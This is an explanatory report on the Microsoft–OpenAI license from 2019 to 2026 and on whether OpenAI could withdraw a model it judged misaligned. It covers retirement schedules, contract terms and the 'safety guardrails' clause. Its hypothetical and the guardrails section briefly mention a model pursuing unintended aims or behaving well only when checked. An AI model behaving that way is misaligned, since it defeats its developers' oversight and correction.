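# Microsoft's License to OpenAI's Models and OpenAI's Power to Withdraw Them

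## The two companies, their models and the meaning of withdrawal

OpenAI is the American company that develops the GPT series of AI models and the chatbot ChatGPT. Microsoft has been its partner since 2019, owns roughly a quarter of it, and holds a license to its models and products that runs through 2032. Microsoft sells OpenAI's models to businesses through Azure, its cloud computing business, and builds them into its own products. Both companies can therefore sell the same model. Suppose OpenAI found that one of its models was misaligned, meaning that it pursued aims or behaved in ways that OpenAI had not intended and would not accept, but Microsoft looked at the same findings and disagreed. Could OpenAI make Microsoft stop running the model?

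Such a dispute would arise within a very large business relationship. Microsoft's *Form 10-K* (2026), its annual report to the US securities regulator, records $24.1 billion of revenue from its commercial arrangements with OpenAI in the year to June 2026, including OpenAI's revenue-sharing payments. Microsoft had also paid $11.9 billion of the $13.0 billion it has committed to invest in OpenAI. It is a shareholder in OpenAI, its main cloud supplier and its licensee, and it competes with OpenAI to sell GPT models to businesses.

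### Weights, hosting, APIs and licenses

A language model consists mostly of its weights, the numbers it learned in training. To answer a request, software loads the weights onto specialised chips, splits the request into tokens (short pieces of text), and uses the weights in a long series of calculations to predict the next token. It repeats this until the answer is complete. Anyone who has the weights, suitable code and enough computers can run the model without the developer. A copy works exactly as well as the original, and deleting one copy doesn't affect the others.

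Most customers never have a copy of a model's weights. They use an API, an interface through which their software sends requests to a model on another company's computers and receives the output. That company can cut a customer off without the customer's cooperation by refusing further requests. Running a model on one's own machines for other people to use is called hosting. Cloud companies such as Microsoft and Amazon do it at scale and usually charge by the token.

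A license is permission from the owner of intellectual property (the licensor) for another party (the licensee) to use that property on stated terms. Granting or ending a license does not in itself move or erase any files. A company could keep its license to a model after losing its last copy. It could also keep a working copy after its license had ended, though it would have no right to run it. Whether Microsoft may legally go on using a model against OpenAI's wishes is therefore a separate question from whether it is able to.

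### Two routes to an OpenAI model

A business can get OpenAI's models from OpenAI or from Microsoft. OpenAI offers them through ChatGPT and its API, and sets the prices, the terms and the date each model is retired there. Microsoft offers them through Microsoft Foundry, the Azure service in which customers choose and run AI models. The OpenAI part of Foundry was long called Azure OpenAI. Foundry customers deal with Microsoft, pay it and plan around its retirement dates.

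GPT-6.2 Astra is the current example of the Microsoft route. Microsoft (2026) announced on November 17 that this model, the newest in OpenAI's Astra family of reasoning models, was generally available in Foundry, along with the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. ("Generally available" is the trade's term for a finished product, as opposed to a preview.) Customers can take it in three forms:

- a global service across 28 Azure regions, billed by usage
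- a service that keeps data processing inside the US, the EU or the Asia-Pacific zone
- reserved capacity for heavy users who want predictable speed and cost

Requests of ordinary length on the global service cost $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Keeping the processing in the EU raises these prices to $9.60 and $48.

Microsoft tests OpenAI's models itself, so it would not have to rely entirely on OpenAI's claims if OpenAI wanted to withdraw one. By the launch of GPT-6.2 Astra, Microsoft had run its own benchmark tests, in which the model was on average more accurate than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, and used substantially fewer output tokens. The tests did not measure alignment. Microsoft also tells customers that they can switch models in Foundry without rebuilding their systems. If that is true in practice, suddenly losing one model would disrupt them less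 than it might seem.

A third route opened recently, after the two companies amended their agreement in April 2026. OpenAI (2026) announced that it could now serve customers on any cloud, though its products would still ship first on Azure unless Microsoft cannot and chooses not to support what a product needs. Microsoft's license also became non-exclusive, so OpenAI may grant the same rights to others, but this does not affect whether OpenAI can take Microsoft's rights back. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on September 3, and Founderz's *ChatGPT-6 and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) listed ChatGPT, OpenAI's API, Azure and Amazon's Bedrock service as the ways to reach it. The model became generally available on Bedrock on September 8, according to AWS's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra is now generally available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026). To withdraw a model everywhere, OpenAI would now have to deal with Amazon as well.

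### Five steps of withdrawal

"Withdrawing" a model sounds like a single act. Between a decision at OpenAI and the disappearance of the last copy there are at least five:

1. OpenAI retires the model from its own products.
2. OpenAI stops supplying Microsoft with new versions.
3. Microsoft ends its customers' access to the model on Azure.
4. Microsoft stops using the model in its own products, such as Copilot.
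5. Everyone who holds a copy deletes it, including copies that someone has fine-tuned.

OpenAI often retires models from its own products. In *Deprecations*, its running list of models being removed from the API, OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and three for specialised variants, while preview models may get as little as two weeks. It reserves the right to move faster where "safety or compliance concerns" require it. OpenAI uses "shut down" to mean that a model is no longer accessible, which does not imply that it has been deleted. It adds that some developers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity and keep using a model after its shutdown date, and in those cases OpenAI must still have the weights. OpenAI can also retire a model from one product and keep it in another. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, it removed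 GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026 but kept it in the API.

Stopping the supply of new versions does not affect the versions Microsoft already has. If a misaligned model were already running on Azure, withholding new versions would give OpenAI leverage over Microsoft but would not fix the problem. It might also conflict with the April 2026 terms, which include a promise to ship first on Azure. Withholding a new model from everyone looks compatible with that promise, but selling it through Amazon while refusing it to Microsoft does not, at least on the published wording.

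On Azure, Microsoft reserves the right to an emergency retirement, with shortened notice, of a model that turns out to have "compliance or security issues". OpenAI's wording, by contrast, covers safety. A leak of customer data would plainly be a security issue, but it is less obvious whether a tendency to deceive users would count. Microsoft, rather than OpenAI, would decide whether to use the procedure.

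Closing Foundry to customers would still leave the model running in Microsoft's own software. When GPT-5 came out in August 2025, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced its launch across the company's platforms, including the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot, according to InfoQ's *OpenAI's GPT-5 Now Generally Available on Microsoft Azure AI Foundry* (2025). In September 2026, GitHub, Microsoft's platform for software developers, added GPT-6 Astra to its coding assistant, GitHub Copilot (GitHub, 2026), and Microsoft's post *Available today* announced the model for Microsoft Copilot. People who use these assistants do not buy a model from a price list or have a Foundry deployment that Microsoft could retire.

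Deletion is the most far-reaching form of withdrawal, and fine-tuning complicates it. Fine-tuning a model means training it further on one's own examples, which produces a version with its own weights or a small set of added ones. On OpenAI's platform, a fine-tuned model works only until OpenAI retires its base model, but Microsoft told Azure customers in July 2025 that fine-tuned models follow a different retirement schedule from their base models. If a base model had a dangerous flaw, the models fine-tuned from it would quite possibly share it, so withdrawing only the base model could leave the flaw in use. Outsiders also have no easy way to confirm that every copy has been deleted.

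OpenAI can retire a model from its own API without any other form of withdrawal taking place. In November 2025 it gave notice that it would remove codex-mini-latest, a small model for writing code, from its API, and it did so on February 12, 2026. In June 2026 Microsoft still listed codex-mini as generally available on Azure, with a retirement date of November 15, nine months after OpenAI's. Since the model was still on sale, its weights must still have existed, and new OpenAI models continued to arrive in Foundry throughout the year. It is not known whether any Microsoft product was using codex-mini, but OpenAI's notice was addressed to developers on its own API and did not require Microsoft to change its products.

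The two companies' schedules for other models show no fixed pattern:

| Model | Shutdown date, OpenAI's API | Retirement date, Azure |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.5-preview | July 14, 2025 | July 14, 2025 |
| o1-preview | July 28, 2025 | July 28, 2025 |
| codex-mini | February 12, 2026 | November 15, 2026 |
| gpt-4o (May 2024 version) | October 23, 2026 | October 1, 2026 |
| gpt-4.1-nano | October 23, 2026 | October 14, 2026 |

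This has confused Azure customers. In April, one customer asked on Microsoft's question-and-answer forum what would replace GPT-4o in the company's eastern Australian region (Fernando, 2026, *Azure OpenAI Australia East Standard*). Jerald Felix, a volunteer moderator, replied that GPT-4o would run there until June 3, that OpenAI's announcements about ChatGPT did not apply to Azure, and that the two followed completely independent policies. Felix does not speak for Microsoft, and the identical dates of 2025 suggest that "completely" is too strong. But the schedules support his narrower point that a retirement at OpenAI does not by itself retire anything at Microsoft.

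These were all routine retirements, however, and there is no sign that safety played a part in any of them. OpenAI had no evident reason to object to Microsoft selling an ageing coding model for a few more months. The codex-mini case shows that the two companies can retire a model at different times, but not what Microsoft would do, or would have to do, if OpenAI asked it to stop selling one.

### What is public about the contract

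The contract between Microsoft and OpenAI would be the natural place to check whether OpenAI can withdraw its models, but the full current version is not public. Outsiders have four kinds of evidence, which vary in quality.

The companies' own announcements are the most direct sources. OpenAI and Microsoft jointly announced a new definitive agreement on October 28, 2025, in a post on OpenAI's website (OpenAI, 2025), and OpenAI summarised the April 2026 amendment in five bullet points. These summaries are probably accurate, because both companies have investors and lawyers who would notice a false one, but the companies choose what to include. None of the five points from April concerns withdrawing a model. The contract may have no such term, or the companies may have preferred not to publicise it.

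Securities filings carry more legal weight but add little here. When Microsoft (2025) reported the October agreement to the regulator, it supplied a copy of the blog post. Its 2026 annual report covers the money in some detail but mentions the agreement in only one sentence. American companies generally have to attach their material contracts to such reports, except for many signed in the ordinary course of business. Microsoft's list has 17 items, including stock plans, indemnification agreements and Nadella's 2014 offer letter, but no agreement with OpenAI. Microsoft does warn investors that an alliance which fails to anticipate changing circumstances may end in early termination or renegotiation, and it names OpenAI as an example of an alliance. This is standard cautionary language that also covers acquisitions and joint ventures, so it doesn't suggest that OpenAI holds a termination right.

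Executives have made many statements, but mostly on questions that interest investors. On its earnings call the day after the October 2025 announcement, Microsoft told analysts that it had made roughly ten times its investment in OpenAI, but this does not help answer questions about switching off a model. Court exhibits can be much franker because neither company's press office selects them, but they tend to be old and are often heavily redacted. The parties have rewritten their contract several times, so an exhibit showing what they agreed in one year is weak evidence of what binds them now.

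OpenAI's initial public offering (IPO) is the most likely way for the current text of its Microsoft agreement to become public. A company that goes public in the United States has to publish a prospectus and, as a rule, file its material contracts, though it can ask to redact sensitive passages. The Microsoft agreement would probably be one of those contracts. OpenAI has already filed for an IPO confidentially, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*, so the regulator can read the draft but the public cannot. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, ruled out going public before the end of the year, citing, among other reasons, the work that safety and alignment would require (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*).

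## The agreements from 2019 to 2026

The Microsoft contract is unlikely to appear in a public prospectus before 2027. Wehner (2026), in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*, reported on June 8 that OpenAI had submitted a confidential S-1, the registration document for an American share sale, and had made no final decision on timing. US rules let a company keep such a filing private until 15 days before it starts presenting its shares to investors, and Altman has ruled out a listing in 2026. Until the prospectus is public, the available sources on the contract are the announced deals and the court papers.

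Those deals covered three separate matters, which news reports have often conflated by calling them all "exclusive". The license allows Microsoft to use OpenAI's models. API exclusivity required OpenAI to run its API only on Azure. The computing terms governed where OpenAI could rent computers to train and run its models. Since January 2025, Microsoft has given up most of its API and computing privileges, while its license has been extended by two years. The table gives the main stages. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a level of AI at which some of Microsoft's rights were to end.

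| Date | License term | Exclusive license? | Hosting and computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | Not reported | Not reported | Microsoft has exclusive cloud rights |
| September 2020 (GPT-3 only) | Not reported | Yes | No change reported |
| January 2023 | Through 2030, by later accounts | Yes | No change reported |
| January 2025 | Through 2030 | Yes | API only on Azure; Microsoft has first refusal on new computing capacity |
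| October 2025 | Through 2032 | Yes, until AGI | API only on Azure until AGI; first refusal ends |
| April 2026 | Through 2032 | No | Any cloud, but products ship first on Azure |

### The first contract

Microsoft began as a supplier of computing to OpenAI. In 2016 OpenAI was a small nonprofit laboratory that ran its research on Amazon's cloud. Altman negotiated for Microsoft to donate $50 million of computing over three years, and in November the companies announced that Azure would be OpenAI's primary cloud platform. This left OpenAI largely free to use other providers. A year later, OpenAI wanted thousands of servers to train a system to play the video game Dota 2. Microsoft found the cost prohibitive, so OpenAI went to Google.

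GeekWire, a technology news site in Seattle, pieced this history together from more than 200 documents. Many were exhibits in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, accuses it of abandoning its nonprofit mission. His lawyers chose the exhibits to support his case, so the record is partial. But the contract terms come largely from sworn testimony and the two companies' memos, which makes them more reliable than terms reported from anonymous briefings.

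In July 2019 Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI, with an option on another billion. In return, it became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and received a license to use OpenAI's technology commercially. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's announcement in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, his record of how OpenAI described the deal over the years. OpenAI wrote that it intended to "license some of our pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its "preferred partner" for commercialising them. This wording covers only part of OpenAI's technology and leaves room for other partners. But the blog post only described an intention, and the contract may have been broader.

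That contract is 36 pages long and became public in 2026 as an exhibit in the Musk trial. The Verge's *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* quotes the contract's definition of AGI, "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", which is almost word for word the definition in OpenAI's 2018 charter. The article does not quote the license grant. Neither The Verge nor GeekWire reports how long the 2019 license was to last or whether OpenAI could have granted the same rights to another company.

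The exact words of the 2019 grant would still leave some doubt about Microsoft's position today. Lawyers who amend a contract usually keep the terms that the parties aren't renegotiating, so language from 2019 could have survived several rounds of changes. But in October 2025 the companies said they had signed a "new definitive agreement", which sounds more like a replacement than an amendment.

Microsoft also got a veto over some of OpenAI's corporate decisions in 2019. According to an internal OpenAI memo from that June, "Major Decisions" needed approval from limited partners (the investors in OpenAI's new for-profit arm) who had together contributed a majority of the money. These decisions included changes to the company's structure, distributions to partners, and any merger or dissolution. Microsoft had contributed 85% of the money, so none of them could go ahead without its approval.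 The decisions GeekWire describes do not include retiring a model, so OpenAI could apparently do that without asking Microsoft. Six years later, the veto over reorganisation gave Microsoft a good deal of bargaining power.

Microsoft expected to make most of its money from running the models. OpenAI capped the profit that any investor could take, and Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, wrote in July 2019 that if OpenAI succeeded, revenue from Azure would far exceed the capped return. Removing a popular model from Azure would therefore have reduced the revenue Microsoft was mainly investing to get. Microsoft's stake has since become somewhat more important relative to that revenue. The 2025 restructuring removed the cap, as GeekWire reported from the trial, and the stake is now worth so much that a serious accident with an OpenAI model could cost Microsoft far more than the lost sales of that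 model.

### A copy of GPT-3

OpenAI introduced the large language model GPT-3 in 2020 and licensed it to Microsoft separately. That September, Statt reported in *Microsoft exclusively licenses OpenAI’s groundbreaking GPT-3 text generation model* that Microsoft could use the model's underlying technology in its products. Musk complained on Twitter that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft", and in October Altman texted him to explain.

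In a private message quoted in The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman*, Altman wrote, "We gave MSFT a copy of GPT-3 to use in their own products." He added that OpenAI remained free to release its own work and would continue to offer API access to everyone. Altman was trying to calm an angry former colleague, so the message isn't a careful statement of contract terms. But he had reason to play down what Microsoft had received, and he still called it a copy, which is much more than API access.

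The message also helps clarify what "exclusive" meant. OpenAI went on selling access to GPT-3 through its own API after the license took effect, but no other company could get the same rights as Microsoft to the underlying technology. A startup could send requests to GPT-3, for example, while Google or Amazon could not obtain the model and build it into their software.

A separate license for a single model suggests that the 2019 contract did not automatically give Microsoft exclusive rights to everything OpenAI would build. By January 2025, Microsoft was describing its rights as covering OpenAI's intellectual property in general. The grant seems to have expanded by then from particular technologies to nearly all of OpenAI's output.

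Part of that growth may have come in March 2021, when the companies closed another investment of up to $2 billion. Altman had written to Microsoft the month before that OpenAI was "happy to move significantly from the term sheet" and wanted to make Microsoft commercially successful. GeekWire doesn't report what happened to the license in that round. The companies did not disclose the investment until January 2023. They could evidently make a large change without the public noticing, so the absence of an announcement is weak evidence that a given term has stayed the same.

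### The 2023 investment and the contract through 2030

Microsoft's largest investment, $10 billion, came in January 2023, two months after ChatGPT launched. Microsoft presented it as the third phase of the partnership, after those of 2019 and 2021. Negotiations had begun the previous summer, and by then Nadella was worried about depending on OpenAI. In an April 2022 email that Musk's lawyers showed the court, he wrote that he didn't want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft.

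The comparison is to IBM's 1980 license for the operating system of its first personal computer. The licensor was Microsoft, then a small company, which kept the right to sell the system to others. Microsoft did so, and IBM's competitors were soon making compatible machines. Nadella testified in May 2026 that Microsoft had been "outsourcing essentially a lot of the core IP development" to OpenAI, so he had wanted to secure access to the partnership's intellectual property while Microsoft built up its own knowledge. A licensee that feared repeating IBM's experience would push hard for rights that the other side could not easily take back. Whether Microsoft got them depends on the contract's termination terms, which Nadella's reported testimony did not cover.

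*Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) reports that Musk's lead trial lawyer, Steven Molo, went through the 2023 terms in court. Molo pointed out that Microsoft had received expanded access to OpenAI's technology, exclusive rights to commercialise its intellectual property, and a right to place 20 engineers across OpenAI's operations during the first three years. Nadella acknowledged that one in ten engineers at OpenAI would then have been a Microsoft employee. This matters for OpenAI's power to withdraw its models because running a model takes know-how as well as weights, and engineers who had worked inside OpenAI for years would have brought some of that know-how back to Microsoft.

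Molo also said that the expanded access included AGI. Other accounts contradict this. GeekWire reported that a declaration of AGI by OpenAI's board would have cut Microsoft off from future models. In *OpenAI and Microsoft Duel Over AGI in High-Stakes Negotiation*, Holmes, Palazzolo and Efrati likewise described such a declaration as the only risk to Microsoft's access, which otherwise ran through 2030. If that was the only risk, OpenAI had no general right to end the license before 2030, for safety or any other reason. But this is a journalistic summary of a long contract, and such contracts nearly always let one party terminate for a serious breach by the other. The journalists probably meant the only risk that anyone was worried about at the time.

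Nadella's emphasis differed from Molo's. He testified that the agreements gave Microsoft rights to OpenAI's intellectual property but not control of the company, according to Waters (2026), in *Nadella’s Courtroom Defense Highlights Microsoft’s Deep Stake in OpenAI Amid Musk Lawsuit*. Molo wanted Microsoft's rights to look sweeping, and Nadella wanted Microsoft to look like an ordinary partner, but they agreed that Microsoft had broad rights to the technology. In a dispute over a misaligned model, those rights would matter more than control of OpenAI, because Microsoft could keep using the model it already had without overruling OpenAI's decision to retire it.

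Microsoft's license to existing models did not reassure it enough when OpenAI nearly fell apart in November 2023. After OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, Microsoft set up a new subsidiary within days and offered to hire him and his staff, at an estimated cost of about $25 billion. Nadella said he had been concerned that they would join a rival such as Google or start a competing company. If the accounts of its license are right, Microsoft could have kept running GPT-4 even if the people who made it left, but it risked losing its supply of better models.

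### Where OpenAI could rent its computers

The first terms to visibly loosen were those on computing. On January 21, 2025, the day OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to build very large data centers in the United States, Microsoft (2025) said that through 2030 it would keep its rights to use OpenAI's intellectual property, "inclusive of model and infrastructure", in products such as Copilot, and that the OpenAI API would remain exclusive to Azure.

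Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to provide OpenAI's new computing capacity and took a right of first refusal instead, according to Thurrott's *Microsoft Announces Changes to OpenAI’s Azure Exclusivity on New Cloud Capacity*. This meant OpenAI had to give Microsoft the chance to supply new capacity before turning to another provider. Microsoft also approved OpenAI's plans to build additional capacity, mainly for research and for training models.

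None of this changed Microsoft's license. OpenAI owned a model trained in an Oracle data center in Texas just as it owned one trained on Azure, and Microsoft had the same rights to use both. But as OpenAI moved more of its training off Azure, Microsoft could no longer count on having a new model's weights on its own machines from the start, and OpenAI would have to deliver them.

### The October 2025 bargain

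By 2025 OpenAI needed Microsoft's consent for its plan to turn its for-profit arm, which had capped returns, into a public benefit corporation. Such a company has ordinary shares and must pursue a stated public purpose alongside profit. Michael Wetter, a corporate development executive at Microsoft, testified that Microsoft's 2019 approval rights covered this change, although Microsoft had no seat on OpenAI's board and, in his words, "zero voting rights". A large financing led by the Japanese investor SoftBank depended on OpenAI completing the conversion by the end of the year.

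The two companies signed a memorandum of understanding on September 11, gave themselves 45 days to settle the terms, and closed the deal on October 28. The deal gave OpenAI its new structure and ended Microsoft's right of first refusal, so OpenAI could buy computing from anyone without first going to Microsoft. OpenAI could also develop some products jointly with other companies, run products other than its API on any cloud, sell API access to US national security customers on any cloud, and release open-weight models (which anyone may download) if they met certain capability criteria. Six days after closing, OpenAI signed a seven-year, $38 billion computing deal with Amazon.

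Microsoft received about 27% of the new corporation and a promise that OpenAI would buy a further $250 billion of Azure services. The agreement extended Microsoft's rights to models and products from 2030 through 2032 and included models built after AGI. OpenAI excluded its consumer hardware from the license, and Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end sooner. Microsoft also gained the right to pursue AGI on its own or with others.

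OpenAI had just committed to renting an enormous number of Azure machines from Microsoft, so it could not withdraw a model as though Microsoft were simply an inconvenient reseller. If the two companies quarreled over a model, they would still have to work together every day on the computing that keeps ChatGPT running. That might encourage a quiet settlement, but it could equally make OpenAI reluctant to raise a concern that it couldn't prove.

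October's terms already gave exclusivity and the license different end dates. OpenAI said Microsoft would have "exclusive IP rights and Azure API exclusivity until Artificial General Intelligence", but Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products through 2032 even if AGI arrived earlier. If OpenAI had declared AGI in 2028 and the independent panel created by the agreement had confirmed it, OpenAI could then have licensed its models to Amazon or Google as well, and Microsoft could have kept using them for at least four more years.

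In one phrase about safety, the October summary states that Microsoft's rights include post-AGI models "with appropriate safety guardrails". The summary does not define a guardrail or name the party that decides what is appropriate. On a reading favourable to OpenAI, the company may insist on conditions before Microsoft can use a very powerful model, and perhaps may withhold the model if Microsoft refuses them. On a narrower reading, Microsoft must have sensible precautions of its own. On either reading, the phrase applies to models built after AGI, so it apparently does not cover a misaligned model that fell short of AGI, even though such a model could do a lot of damage.

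### Azure keeps the API, for two more months

On February 27, 2026, OpenAI announced new funding and a partnership with Amazon. Microsoft and OpenAI said in a joint statement the same day that nothing in their relationship had changed. Microsoft kept its exclusive license to OpenAI's models and products, and Azure remained the exclusive cloud provider for "stateless" OpenAI APIs.

An API is stateless if the server keeps nothing between requests, so the customer's software has to send everything the model needs each time, including any earlier conversation. A stateful service stores this data itself, which is convenient for AI agents that work on a task for hours. OpenAI and Amazon were planning a stateful service called the Stateful Runtime Environment, which SiliconANGLE (2026) described as helping developers manage the data that agents use.

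The October summary had referred to Azure API exclusivity without the word "stateless", so readers could not have known that exclusivity covered only one kind of API. The full contract may have made this distinction all along, and the companies said that the agreements had always contemplated collaborations like the one with Amazon. The published summaries of the license might therefore leave out important details.

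The February arrangement also put Microsoft in a strong practical position. OpenAI could decide to stop offering a model, but Microsoft owned most of the machines that would have to stop running it. Stateless calls to OpenAI's models from products it developed with Amazon had to run on Azure, as did calls from customers who bought the API directly from OpenAI. OpenAI's own products, including Frontier, its platform for business agents, were also to stay on Azure.

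### What changed in April 2026

This arrangement lasted exactly two months. On April 27, 2026, the day of jury selection in the Musk trial, the companies announced an amended agreement. OpenAI already had cloud deals with Amazon and Google, as Foley (2026) points out in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*. The amendment gave OpenAI Microsoft's permission to offer all of OpenAI's products to customers through any cloud provider. It also removed the restriction on stateless APIs, so an Amazon customer could now send an ordinary request to an OpenAI model running on Amazon's machines.

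Azure lost its exclusivity but kept two privileges. Microsoft remains OpenAI's "primary cloud partner", much as it was described in 2016, though the published terms set no minimum share of OpenAI's business that it must receive. OpenAI's products also ship first on Azure, unless Microsoft "cannot and chooses not to support the necessary capabilities". Read literally, this requires both conditions to hold before OpenAI can launch elsewhere first, but Foley paraphrases the exception as applying when Microsoft is unable or unwilling. If Microsoft could host a new model but declined because of the expense, OpenAI could launch it first on another cloud under Foley's reading, but arguably not under the literal one.

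The published terms don't specify the length of Azure's head start. It was short for GPT-6 Astra, since Amazon had the finished product five days after OpenAI launched the model. If a new model had a hidden flaw, shipping first on Azure could mean that Microsoft's customers were the first outside OpenAI to run into it, but a few days are hardly enough to study a model's alignment in any depth.

The license changed in one respect, from exclusive to non-exclusive. According to OpenAI, it still covers models and products and still ends in 2032, as it did under the October terms. The April post does not cover research methods, consumer hardware or safety guardrails. Because it announces an amendment, October's terms on these subjects presumably still apply, though only the full text could confirm this.

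Microsoft also stopped paying OpenAI a share of revenue. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue through 2030 at the same percentage, up to a total cap. The Information put that cap at $38 billion, according to GeekWire's trial report. OpenAI's payments no longer depend on its technological progress, which Willison takes to mean that the AGI clause no longer applies.

While Microsoft paid OpenAI a share of what it earned from OpenAI's models, taking a model off Azure cost both companies money. Now that those payments have ended, OpenAI gives up no such income when a model leaves Azure, and some of the customers might move to OpenAI's own API. Microsoft would bear most of the immediate loss. It would therefore have good reason to suspect a commercial motive if OpenAI asked it to stop selling a model that OpenAI went on selling itself. OpenAI's safety concern would be more believable if it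 withdrew the model everywhere, because it would then lose its own sales too.

### Why a non-exclusive license is still a license

The April amendment ended Microsoft's exclusivity without bringing OpenAI closer to getting its models back. The license permits Microsoft to use the models, while exclusivity was a separate promise by OpenAI not to give anyone else the same permission. When Microsoft released OpenAI from that promise, OpenAI became free to deal with Amazon, but it did not gain any say over how Microsoft uses its license.

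The IBM case that troubled Nadella illustrates the difference. IBM's license to Microsoft's operating system was non-exclusive from the beginning. This was a commercial disaster for IBM, because its competitors could buy nearly the same system, but IBM could keep selling its own version for years because its rights didn't end when others received the same ones. Microsoft has been in roughly IBM's position since April 2026, with OpenAI as the licensor. Microsoft faces more competition in selling GPT models, but its right to sell them is no weaker than before.

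A license can be revocable or irrevocable whether or not it is exclusive. An owner might grant an exclusive license that it can cancel on 30 days' notice, or a non-exclusive one that it can never cancel. Outsiders therefore cannot infer whether OpenAI can revoke Microsoft's license from the fact that it was once exclusive and is now non-exclusive. That depends on the terms on termination, breach and suspension, which the companies' summaries of October 2025 and April 2026 do not include.

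The April agreement did improve OpenAI's position indirectly. Until then, a serious dispute with Microsoft would have endangered OpenAI's only way to offer its ordinary API. OpenAI can now reach the same customers through Amazon or another provider, so it would risk less by refusing Microsoft new models or taking it to court. Either step would put pressure on Microsoft, but its success would depend on how badly Microsoft wanted to keep the disputed model.

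The license also has an end date, but 2032 is too late to help with a model that turned out to be dangerous in 2026. OpenAI and Microsoft commonly retire a model within two or three years of its launch, so they would probably have removed this one from Azure long before the license expired anyway. The date could matter for models released near the end of the term. "Through 2032" might mean that Microsoft must then stop using every OpenAI model, or that it stops receiving new models but may keep running the ones it has. The published wording fits the first reading better, because "through 2032" applies to the license itself and not just to the delivery of new models, but it doesn't rule out the second.

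## What the license covers and leaves out

The 2032 date applies to only part of OpenAI's intellectual property (IP). In October 2025 the two companies sorted the IP into categories with different end dates, and the outcome of a dispute over a misaligned model could depend on which category the model fell into. The table is based on the summary that OpenAI published.

| Category | What it contains | How long Microsoft's rights last |
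|---|---|---|
| Models | Not defined, but apparently OpenAI's models other than those meant only for internal use or research | Through 2032 |
| Models built after AGI | Not defined further | Through 2032, "with appropriate safety guardrails" |
| Products | Not defined | Through 2032 |
| Research IP | Confidential methods used to develop models and systems, and models meant only for internal use or research | Until an expert panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever comes first |
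| Data center technology | IP related to data center hardware and software | Microsoft keeps its rights, with no separate end date published |
| Consumer hardware | OpenAI's devices for consumers | No rights |

The companies give no examples of the confidential methods, but these are presumably things like which data the researchers used in a training run, in what order, and how they rewarded good answers. A company that knew the methods but lacked the weights would have to pay for the whole training run itself. Having only the weights would let it run the model, but it would struggle to build the next one. The shorter term on research IP therefore limits Microsoft's ability to build its own successors to GPT more than its ability to run the models it already has.

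OpenAI then says that research IP does not include the model's weights, its architecture (how its calculations fit together), its inference code (the software that runs the model to answer requests) or its fine-tuning code. These are nearly everything needed to run and adapt a model. Microsoft "retains these non-Research IP rights". If the companies had counted weights as research IP, Microsoft's right to run GPT models would have ended in 2030 at the latest, and possibly much sooner.

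Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist who keeps public notes on the industry, found this passage unclear and asked whether Microsoft has rights to both kinds of IP, just on different terms. It almost certainly does, since the companies would have no reason to set an end date for research rights that Microsoft lacked. OpenAI never explicitly states that Microsoft keeps the weights through 2032, but the license to "models" through 2032 implies it, because a right to a model without its weights would be worth very little. That reasoning doesn't extend to data center technology, which is not a model and not obviously a product.

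The missing definition of "products" may also matter. A product such as ChatGPT consists of a model plus the instructions, filters and tools around it, and Microsoft can use the same model with different ones. The model might then behave acceptably in ChatGPT and badly in Copilot, or the reverse. The two companies could disagree in good faith about whether the fault was in the weights.

### "With appropriate safety guardrails"

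A guardrail usually means a measure that limits what an AI system can do, such as a filter that blocks dangerous answers or a rule that a person must approve certain actions. The October summary doesn't define the term, and a press office could have shortened any of several very different contract clauses to those four words.

The contract might make guardrails a condition on use, so that Microsoft's license would cover running a post-AGI model only while suitable guardrails were in place. OpenAI could then object even after delivering the model, but it would have to show that Microsoft's guardrails were inadequate. The dispute would be about the quality of filters and monitors, and Microsoft could win it without settling whether the model was misaligned.

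A weaker version would only require Microsoft to apply filters. If Microsoft failed to do so, OpenAI could allege a breach and perhaps claim damages, but Microsoft would not automatically lose its permission to run the model. Filters also protect better against misuse than against misalignment. They can stop a model from explaining how to make a nerve agent, but they are less effective against a model that behaves well only when someone is checking.

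OpenAI would gain the most if the phrase let it refuse to deliver a model. It could then withhold a post-AGI model until Microsoft showed that it had adequate safeguards, or until such safeguards existed. Refusal would help only before delivery, unless the contract also let OpenAI recall what it had supplied.

The phrase probably applies only to post-AGI models. The companies were adding a new and possibly very powerful class of models to the license, so one would expect them to add a safety term for it. Because the phrase follows a comma at the end of a sentence about the whole extension to 2032, a lawyer might argue that it governs ordinary models too. That seems a stretch, and the comma may have come from whoever wrote the blog post.

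OpenAI's April 2026 announcement does not repeat the phrase, although it presumably survived the amendment. But if the companies have dropped their procedure for deciding when AGI has arrived, it is hard to see how anyone would establish that a model was post-AGI and therefore subject to the guardrails.

### How Microsoft describes its access

Microsoft's executives describe the license in more generous terms than the October summary does. In a November 2025 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Nadella said that Microsoft would have access to OpenAI's models for seven more years, which in his view gave it a top-tier model to use and build on "with full flexibility".

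Nadella also said that Microsoft planned to fine-tune GPT models by reinforcement learning, which means letting a model attempt tasks and rewarding it for success. It would also do some "mid-training", a heavier round of training on new data, using data that only Microsoft has. His example was Excel Agent, which Microsoft built by teaching a GPT model to work with a spreadsheet's formulas and other internal parts instead of just the picture on the screen. Cloud customers can do some fine-tuning without having the model's weights, but mid-training normally requires both the weights and the code to train them. These plans therefore fit the published list of what Microsoft keeps.

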